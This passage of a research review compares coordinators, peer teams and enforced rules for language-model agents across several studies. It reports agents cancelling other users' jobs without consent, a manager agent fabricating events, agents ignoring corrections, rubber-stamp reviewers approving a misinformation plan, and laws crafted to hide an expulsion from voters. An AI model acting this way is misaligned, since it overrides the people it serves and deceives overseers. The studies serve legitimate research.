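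Sharing the budget equally would not work well either. With 25 million tokens each, Nadia and Omar would both finish 13 jobs, and Rosa would have little more than a quarter of what her build needs. A better plan is to finish all of Nadia's jobs for 72 million tokens and five of Viktor's for 27 million, and cancel the rest. Every agent can see the full list of jobs and cancel any of them, but knows only how important its own user's jobs are. The coordinator reads all four descriptions in its first message.

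Larger teams left more of their members idle. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 but rose from about 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole change.

Low participation is harmful when the few active agents look after only their own users' jobs, but not necessarily when one coordinator manages every job. Opus 5 agents never stopped another user's job without consent, and Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode. The GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. These counts are less certain than the scores, because a language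 model judged consent and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

The score also leaves out how the benefits are divided. In the example above, the better plan gives Omar and Rosa nothing. Both had said they could wait or accept cuts, but a user who had not said so would have reason to object to a coordinator that maximizes the total.

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a team lead that had no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

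The setup of that last comparison favoured the lead. Every lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good per token, not to aim for equal shares, and to decide within 15 minutes. The coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done better. The researchers also had to discard 227 of 500 Sonnet 5 episodes with the strongest kind of lead, compared with 86 of 500 without a lead, because of errors at the company supplying the model. If errors were more common in busy episodes, the remaining episodes may not be typical.

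### A stated order for merging code

The second environment separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of having clear priorities. Each of four agents has to repair a faulty change to a shared program and merge it before a release freeze. In the hardest scenario they have one test machine and 105 minutes, but the four changes need 130 minutes of testing. The best plan is to drop the least important change, an improvement to how web links are displayed, and merge the other three, which include a security fix.

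Across three scenarios, peers merged the more important of two changes first in 19% to 49% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. A random order would put the more important change first about half the time. The queue was first come, first served, so less important changes may have gone ahead because they were ready sooner.

The researchers tried many remedies. The table shows the value merged in the hardest scenario, as a percentage of the best plan.

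| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Peers | 65 | 55 |
| Peers with a lead that has no further guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Peers with a written charter and no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Peers told the order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| Peers told the order and to drop the last change | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and peers told the order | 45 | 67 |
| Lead and peers told the order, with the lead dropping the last change at once | 95 | 96 |

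The charter asked the agents to treat the four changes as one release, agree on an order early, and rank the changes by value per minute of testing. A fictional release manager gave the agents the order of priority, which the coordinator had to decide for itself.

A lead without guidance made both models' teams worse. Even when everyone knew the order, Opus 5 teams with a lead merged less than half as much value as those without one, unless the lead immediately ruled out the last change. Delay is a likely reason, because each agent got one turn every five simulated minutes and saw new comments only when its turn began. An agent waiting for the lead's decision could leave the test machine idle. Waiting did less harm with the token budget, which lasted all night.

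The last four rows are based on only four or five episodes each, compared with 16 to 20 for the others. They suggest that a clear order can replace a lead, but there are too few episodes to tell which wording is best. For example, when also told to drop the last change, Opus 5 did worse and Sonnet 5 did much better, but part of this difference may be due to chance.

### A fully booked clinic

In the clinic, urgent patients call over a morning when every appointment is taken. An agent has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient by a deadline, and find a new time for the patient whose appointment it moved. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 members. All of them can read and edit the calendar and the patients' notes.

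The relevant facts about a patient may come in one call or be scattered over several. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. Over an hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. The two drugs interact, so he needs the test that day, but neither call shows this by itself.

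The table shows how often teams and coordinators booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one, in percent.

| Model | Team, one call | Coordinator, one call | Team, scattered | Coordinator, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
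| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, the coordinator's advantage was small until the facts were scattered, as expected if its main benefit was having all the information in one place. Opus 5 teams did about equally badly either way. They usually had the facts but did not act on them. In 80% of the scattered cases they missed, some agent knew everything relevant by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient knew all of this when it last acted. Those agents most often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With Sonnet 5, a single agent had all the facts in only 47% of the missed cases.

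The researchers kept only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed at least 80% of the time. They wanted to ensure that the work was feasible, but choosing scenarios that suit a coordinator may also exaggerate its advantage over a team.

Teams without a message channel did as well here as teams with one, or better, with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, teams without messaging succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with it in the same episodes. The agents could still coordinate through notes and the calendar, and they may have saved time because sending a message ended an agent's turn. GPT-5.6-terra's result may be partly technical, because the software running the experiment retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the model's 120 episodes without messaging and left some patients' calls unanswered.

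New instructions made the largest difference. The researchers told every agent not to end an urgent patient's call without a same-day booking unless a clinician had said the patient could wait. They also told the agents to act on information about a patient even if it came from a relative, and to book before doing anything else. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates. But the coordinators never received these instructions, so the result does not show that a team is better than a coordinator when both have the same instructions.

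The original instructions may have caused some of the failures. They allowed agents to move routine patients to make room for urgent ones, but told agents to use the waiting list when no suitable appointment was available. An agent could easily read this as permission to put an urgent patient on the list.

### Unread messages and a group order

In the fourth environment, agents representing 4, 8 or 16 people place one food order or book one trip for the group. One person has made a request that affects the others. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92.00 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, left a note asking the group not to spend the budget on the restaurant's certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes are enough. An order that follows his note costs $91.90, so one extra item would exceed the budget.

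Only the agent that opened the shared cart can check out. In 94% to 99% of the team episodes that ended with an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that checked out. But agents received messages only at the start of a turn, so an agent in the middle of a long turn could check out before seeing the request. The request was in the agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of these episodes, depending on the model. The group honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

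Unread messages explain only part of the gap, because even agents that had received the request honoured it less often than the Claude coordinators did. Agents also made edits that went against the request, such as removing an item the person had asked for, in 65% to 77% of episodes. A language model labelled 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes as ones where agents invented facts about a person. The researchers did not compare these labels with human judgements, and they do not claim that the edits or inventions caused the failures.

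To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran a sample of episodes in which Claude teams had failed. The table shows the percentage of reruns in which the team honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No checkout while messages are unread | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same check, plus notes on each item and approval by each person's agent | 78.9 | 72.0 |

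Many failures disappeared on a plain rerun with nothing changed (first row), so the unread-message check's 73.1% includes rescues that would have happened anyway. The check's rescue rate is about 28 percentage points higher than the plain rerun's for Opus 5 and 32 points higher for Sonnet 5.

Giving a lead the sole right to check out had no effect, probably because the lead could also commit the group before reading its messages, without the information it needed to decide well.

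Rerunning only failed episodes cannot show whether the unread-message check would make otherwise successful episodes fail. The group had 21 minutes to order, and a steady flow of messages might block checkout until time ran out. The rates also leave out reruns that ended without an order, which would hide this problem. This omission has a limited effect on the figures above, though, because at least 119 of the 142 Opus 5 reruns and 163 of the 186 Sonnet 5 reruns were included. If every omitted rerun with the check were counted as a failure, the success rates with the check would still be about 61% and 55%, well above those of the plain reruns.

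The researchers also tried house rules in fresh episodes, telling agents not to check out until everyone had chosen something and not to change another person's items without asking that person's agent. Success rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, but more than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. Agents often broke the rule against changing other people's items, but they could not check out with unread messages once the program blocked it.

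### Which remedies changed the environment

| Remedy | Type of intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator instead of peers | Environment: one agent sees every request | Better on average in all four settings for the Claude models |
| Lead that alone can change jobs | Mixed: an extra agent and new permissions, with new instructions | Better at every team size |
| Lead that advises on jobs | Mixed: an extra agent, with new instructions | Better at every team size |
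| Order of priority for merging | Agent: instructions | Large gain for Opus 5, smaller for Sonnet 5 |
| Stricter booking rules | Agent: instructions | Large gain |
| House rules for group orders | Agent: instructions | Moderate gain |
| Only a lead can check out | Environment: permissions | No gain |
| No checkout with unread messages | Environment: a program rejects the action | Large gain in reruns |

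Many of the largest gains came from instructions, some of which could be built into the environment instead. A release manager could post the order of priority on a page that every agent reads, and the merge queue could reject changes that are out of order. The clinic's software could keep an urgent call open until it has a booking or a clinician's name. The researchers did not test these versions, and enforcement could do harm if the software misclassified the urgency of a call.

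The effect of the leads in the token budget is harder to classify. Adding an agent and changing permissions alter the environment, but the researchers also told the lead how to rank jobs and told the other agents to follow its decisions. Giving the ranking rule to peers without a lead would separate these effects. The charter in the merge queue came close to such a test. On the hardest scenario, Opus 5 peers with the charter did better than Opus 5 peers with an unguided lead.

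### What a single coordinator has to manage

A coordinator avoids many messages and handoffs, which can also reduce token use. Running each MAMUBench scenario once with an Opus 5 peer-to-peer team used about 3.4 billion tokens, while all the formations combined used about 5.4 billion.

It also has more to keep track of. According to *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent shared by an organization must know who is making a request, how much authority that person has, and what each person may see. It must also know who said what, whether a later decision has replaced an earlier one, how to resolve conflicting requests, and whose needs it has to meet before a task is complete. For instance, a manager may overrule an engineer's date for a product launch without being entitled to see everything the engineer has told the agent. Zhuang and colleagues say earlier tests show that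 current agents still struggle with such work.

The results above do not account for privacy. In the dinner scenario, each peer could open only its own user's notes, while the coordinator could open the health notes of all four colleagues. The score rewarded a good order and did not penalize an agent for revealing what it had read. People who work for competing companies might not accept a shared coordinator, however well it performed.

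### A manager that ignored bad news

A lead that delegates work depends on what its subordinates report and has to respond when something goes wrong. *From MAS to MARS* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated team of hospital robots. A manager directed three robots that had to guide a health worker to a patient's room, collect the worker's details and display the team's roles. The worker was unavailable, so the manager had to find a replacement or ask a person for help. Each of the robots' simulated tools returned a scripted result.

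In the first study, the robots ran on GPT-4o within CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams. Adding a knowledge base that described each robot's role, its tools and the steps for handling failures raised the average score from 45.29% to 72.94%, but the score for handling reported problems stayed at zero. In all ten runs, the manager failed to deal with a reported problem in time, and a robot used a tool reserved for another robot. In eight runs, the manager did work that belonged to its subordinates and delegated some of its own.

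The second study changed the flow of messages. After every task, the program gave the next turn to the manager, which had to respond, and each subordinate had to interpret its tool's result before reporting back. The average score rose to 88.97%, and the score for handling problems rose to 90%. But in 2 of the 20 runs, the manager delegated nothing and invented the whole sequence of events.

Bai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in handling problems to the two-way communication. The evidence is only suggestive, because they also switched from the CrewAI framework to AutoGen, and the first study had only five runs per condition. They did not test the manager's forced turn, which changed the environment, separately from the extra step of interpretation, which is closer to a change in the agents. They also did not test a team without a manager, so the results show how a hierarchy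 can fail but not whether these robots needed one.

With OpenAI's o3, which has stronger reasoning than GPT-4o, the manager made detailed plans with time limits and fallback steps in all 20 runs, while GPT-4o never did. But subordinates running on o3 ignored the manager's corrections in 9 runs, which never happened with GPT-4o. The o3 agents also repeated finished tasks without explanation in all 20 runs, compared with one run for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the example shows that a lead can notice an error and still be unable to get it fixed if the other agents don't follow its instructions.

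### Constraints that disappear when a manager divides the work

Central direction can also meet the stated goal but violate a limit everyone was supposed to respect. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with organizations of agents that had different roles and a common goal. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants on business problems based on real cases in which US regulators had penalized companies. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

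With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations met the business goals better on average but followed Anthropic's published rules for the model's behaviour less closely. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing which system wrote them gave the organizations an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more tasks, and the automatic grader gave refusals perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in that grader's scores.

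The records suggest that the limits got lost partly because managers split the job into narrow parts. An agent asked only for a financial projection seldom considered the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, while 37 of 50 organizations relied on a language model alone.

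The comparison is between one agent and many, not between leads and peers. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting organizations with different structures and found that structure made little difference, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke designs scored slightly lower on both business goals and ethics. So having a manager does not seem to be the main cause. The problem more likely comes from giving agents parts of a job without the limits that apply to the whole, which can also happen in a flat team.

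The effect also varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent difference, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Adding reviewers did not remove the difference where it appeared. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve changes without checking whether they conflicted with their own work. In one run, an agent that had written a more balanced method for ranking news approved another agent's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

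## Quotas, penalties, contracts and mediators

Companies that would not let one coordinator see all their business can still agree on rules for their separate agents. They need rules most in social dilemmas, where promises have little force and a better communication network only spreads those promises to more agents. Rules can make breaking a promise unprofitable or impossible.

### Five rules in a prisoner's dilemma

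In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used these payoffs for each agent:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point, and the other agent gains 2. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

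A quota is a limit on how much an agent may do or take. If a program enforces a quota of zero defections, both agents have to cooperate, and each gets a payoff of 2.

A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule. A fine of 1.5 for defecting lowers the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 for cooperating. Any fine above 1 is enough to deter defection if every defection is fined. If an inspector catches only half of them, the fine has to be above 2.

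A binding contract is an agreement that somebody enforces once the agents have accepted it. Suppose both agents accept that a defector must pay the other 1.5. If only one defects, both end up with 1.5. Like the fine, the payment discourages defection, but it also compensates the agent that cooperated.

A mediator is a party to which agents may delegate their move, and it announces in advance what it will do. Here, it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but if only one delegates, it defects for that agent. An agent can therefore delegate without the risk of cooperating alone.

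The table shows what an agent gets under each rule. "Comply" means to cooperate or, with the mediator, to delegate.

| Rule | Comply, other complies | Defect, other complies | Comply, other defects | Defect, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine of 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contract with a payment of 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Mediator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fine and the contract each make complying the better choice whatever the other agent does. Under the mediator, complying is better only if the other agent also complies, and it makes no difference if the other agent defects.

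Reputation is a record of an agent's past behaviour that its future partners can see. It matters only to an agent that expects to play again. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and partners cooperate only with agents that have never defected. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 points per round, for an average total of $2/(1-0.8) = 10$. An agent that always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of $3 + 0.8/(1-0.8) = 7$. Cooperating earns more points on average whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

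Two agents that keep meeting can do the same from memory, without a public record. When partners change, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector may get a bad record itself, unless the record also shows who its partner was.

### A lake shared by five agents

Suppose a lake holds 100 fish. Each month the fish that remain double in number, but the lake can't support more than 100. If $S_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $H_t$ is the total catch, then

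$$S_{t+1} = \min\bigl(100,\ 2(S_t - H_t)\bigr).$$

If five agents catch 10 fish each, 50 remain and double to 100, so the agents can repeat this every month indefinitely. If they catch 12 each, 40 remain and double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 fish but take the 40 that are left, which empties the lake. They catch 160 fish in total, compared with 600 over a year at 10 each per month.

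Now suppose only one agent takes 12 fish, and only once. The next month starts with 96 fish, so the group has to catch 46 instead of 50 to refill the lake. If all five cut back equally, each gives up 0.8 of a fish. The agent that took two extra fish still gains 1.2 overall, while the others each lose 0.8. But if all five take two extra, each has to give up four the next month. That makes overfishing a social dilemma, at least for an agent that expects the others to share the cutback. A fine of more than 0.6 of a fish per extra fish would remove the gain.

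If no agent cuts back, the shortfall doubles every month, from 4 fish to 8, 16, 32 and 64. The agents then exhaust the lake in the sixth month, even though all of them went back to 10 fish after the first month.

A fixed quota of 10 therefore keeps a full lake full but can't stop the decline of one that has dropped to 96 fish, so the quota has to depend on the stock. A quota of $S_t/10$ per agent keeps the stock where it is, and a quota of $(S_t - 50)/5$ per agent refills a lake of at least 50 fish in one month. With 96 fish, the second formula allows each agent 9.2.

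### GovSim, with and without laws

The fishing lake in GovSim, the benchmark mentioned earlier, works this way. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. The agents chose their catches privately and at the same time, then saw what everyone had taken and talked about it. No program enforced the limits they agreed on. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Most of the smaller models exhausted it almost at once.

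Discussion helped the agents avoid overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had sustained the resource in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. Agents have more reason to keep such an agreement here than in a game played once, because an agent that breaks it has to deal with the others again the next month.

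But the agreements were easy to disrupt. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs out of 15, but the average agent's total catch also fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8.

Some of the failures came from poor arithmetic rather than greed. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. A designer could give agents the same information by posting a sustainable catch each month, without penalizing agents that exceed it.

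Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a modified version of the lake scenario. Each agent needed seven fish per round, and it starved and left the game if it ran out of both fish and savings. Without laws, at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. This figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 53.3%, which also includes the pasture and the river, where models did worse than at the lake.

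In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs. A checker tried each law on a copy of the game and rejected any that created or destroyed savings. The agents then voted, and the game ran every approved law in all later rounds. A law could cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Unlike the spoken agreements in the original GovSim, these laws changed the agents' payoffs and permitted actions.

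The table shows how often the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, based on 40 runs per condition.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough fish for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks until it has just too few for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until it can feed only four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first lake is promising but uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.035$), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made ($p = 0.211$).

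In the third lake, the sustainable catch falls to 28 fish per round, while five agents need 35. No catch limit can close that gap, because a rule can only divide the fish available. Rehm then gave the group a treasury of 100 fish, enough to cover the shortfall for 14 rounds, although the agents still had to pass a law to share it out. The extra fish raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs. Letting the models reason at length also raised the rate to 27.5%, but in all 11 of those successful runs the group had expelled at least one agent.

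### Who pays for punishment

The fines in the examples above cost nothing to impose. In many experiments with people, players can punish one another only at their own expense. The public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) applies the same rule to language models. In each round, an agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each unit of punishment costs the punisher one token. This creates a second social dilemma on top of the first, because if punishment makes a free-rider contribute, every member gains but only the punisher pays, so each would rather leave the job to someone else.

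People often overcome it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which punishment by peers sustained cooperation and people moved voluntarily to groups that allowed it. Language models may not respond the same way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared agents with people in a public goods game. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, described earlier, punishment also used up much of what the agents had earned. If a program imposes the fines instead, no agent has to volunteer to punish or bear the cost of doing so.

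### Which mechanisms held up

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense. Both would do well at $5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads them down to $2.

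The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. They were instructed to maximize their own points. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the game used the winning design. Agents could still refuse the contract or choose not to delegate to the mediator.

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

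| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, without those records | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each support full cooperation between selfish agents. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under any of them, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to accept a contract or trust a partner. The theory therefore doesn't predict which outcome the agents will reach.

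Reputation did worst because the agents didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so an agent had little to gain from keeping a good record. They did punish bad behaviour, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. A contract changes the payoff for the present move, so its effect doesn't depend on what later partners decide.

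A group often needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them.

Contracts also moved points between agents, so a high total can include a bad deal for one of them. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if all the agents had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

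Scores were near-perfect after selection because the simulation changed which models took part, and those that handled the mechanisms badly became rare. The scores are therefore not evidence that any model learned to cooperate. The simulation shows that the rules determine which models do well, since selection without a mechanism favoured defectors and lowered the average payoff.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

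*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested mechanisms in 1,535 written scenarios about AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game, such as the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. Without mechanisms, 15 models made the socially best choice in 61% of cases.

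The researchers then described five mechanisms to six models: messages before the choice, contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each player. The share of socially best choices rose by 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini and by up to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2. Averaged over models, the gain ranged from 0.03 for contracts to 0.31 for the mediator.

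These mechanisms were only text added to the prompt, with no program enforcing them, so this was an agent intervention. Models' responses to a described rule may depend heavily on how it is worded. Just adding numerical payoffs to the scenarios reduced the share of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The mediator's recommendation may also have worked partly by showing the models which option to choose.

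The results for Chicken show why enforcement matters. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would prefer the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Descriptions of contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and descriptions of messages raised it to 26%. Models often drove straight on when told that the other driver would swerve. A contract that forced either driver to swerve would have made a crash impossible.

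### A market that barely adjusted

Prices are another way to ration a scarce resource. When demand rises, a seller can charge more and pay more to attract workers. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested whether agents would do this in a simulated town based on Lakeside in Pokhara, Nepal. One hundred agents worked and shopped in a program that accounted for every rupee, and those who owned businesses could set their prices and wages.

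The researchers compared runs with few tourists and runs with 12 times as many arrivals, each lasting two simulated weeks:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

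Wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue because nearly all the extra money stayed with the businesses. Owners could change prices at any time, but the agents used the pricing tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run. Twenty agents were also given 5,000 rupees each directly, and 13 days later they still held about 97% of it.

Regmi and colleagues note that the town's prices were sticky partly by design, and they did not test whether a reminder to owners would have changed anything. Two weeks is also a short time for wages to rise, even among people. The experiment shows that a designer who supplies prices, wages and the power to change them can't assume that agents will use them, but it doesn't show that language models are unable to run a market.

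In the same town, the platform limited conversations by rejecting any invitation to talk if an agent was already in too many. About 97% of invitations failed, mostly for this reason, and the agents kept sending them with no detectable change in behaviour. The limit held because the program enforced it, whereas a price or a fine has no effect on an agent that ignores it. However, the agents wasted many actions on rejected invitations.

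### Who sets the rules, and how agents get around them

Agents that write their own rules may reject the ones they need. In Rehm's experiment, agents passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named an agent to be expelled. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote removed this deadlock but did not ensure good laws. Every expulsion passed, but the success rate in the poorest lake rose only from 2.5% to 15.0%, and that increase may be due to chance.

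The form of a law also affected the vote. Rehm varied when one law would expel an agent. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come in a later crisis and the preview showed no effect. Giving voters the full program did not close this gap. An agent could therefore hide a rival's expulsion from the preview by making it conditional on a later crisis. To counter this, a designer could have the checker test each law on a shrinking lake as well as on the present one.

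An outside party can set payments instead, but it may not know how large they need to be. Suppose an agent earns 3 from a fast job that slows everyone else down, and 2 from a slower job that saves the others 4. Any payment above 1 will make it choose the slower job, and the others can afford to pay up to 4. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a method that first tries payments to learn which ones work, then uses them to steer the agent. Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, the average loss from imperfect payments shrinks towards zero. But an agent that understood the method could turn down a payment of 1.1, hoping for one of 3.

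Agents can also obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine competing reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. A deposit on each booking would make phantom bookings expensive, but it would also burden honest customers. Trivedi and colleagues add that rules work only while participants accept them, because those who see a rule as illegitimate will resist it, evade it or leave.

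Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also support collusion. Sellers, for example, could use a binding contract to hold one another to a high price. Whoever enforces contracts between agents therefore has to decide which ones to refuse.

Even a simple quota depends on knowing who owns each agent. If each agent at the lake may catch 10 fish and one owner secretly registers a second agent, the total catch rises to 60, and the lake is empty in the third month. A quota for each owner would prevent this if the program can tell which agents belong to whom.

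## Computing better layouts and networks

People chose nearly all the networks and rules described so far, usually from a short list. A program can instead compare thousands of options, including irregular ones that people would be unlikely to think of. Roboticists have done this for warehouse floor layouts, and other researchers have used related methods to choose which language-model agents should exchange messages.

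### Two levels of choice

Let $E$ be a set of possible environments, such as every way of placing 240 shelves on a floor. Let $\pi(e)$ be how the agents behave in environment $e$, and let $J$ be the group's performance. The designer wants the environment

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in E} J(e, \pi(e)).$$

At the outer level of this problem, the designer chooses $e$, and at the inner level, the agents respond to it. The designer must work out that response again for every candidate. If the agents follow a fixed program, the designer can run it in the new environment. If they learn or pursue their own interests, the designer has to find the behaviour they will settle into. Recording how the agents behave in the present environment $e_0$ and calculating $J(e, \pi(e_0))$ would take much less work, but the answer can be badly wrong.

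The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes. The drivers divide equally between the two routes, so each trip takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

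Now the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes, so the other drivers switch too. Once all 4,000 use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody gains by switching back, because either old route would now take 85. Closing the road would save every driver 15 minutes, but a designer who assumed that everyone else would keep to the old routes when one driver switched would expect the road to help.

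The same road would help slightly if a central planner assigned the routes. The planner could send 500 drivers over the shortcut, which would take them 45 minutes, and 1,750 along each old route, which would take 67.5 minutes. The average would be 64.7 minutes. So the best network depends on whether drivers choose their own routes or follow directions.

### Rearranging a warehouse

Warehouse robots suit this kind of search because a single program often plans every robot's path. Researchers can keep the planner fixed, change the floor layout and run the simulation again. The floor is a grid of tiles, and at each time step a robot moves to a neighbouring tile or waits. Two robots can't share a tile or swap places. A robot that reaches its goal gets a new one, and throughput is the average number of goals reached per time step.

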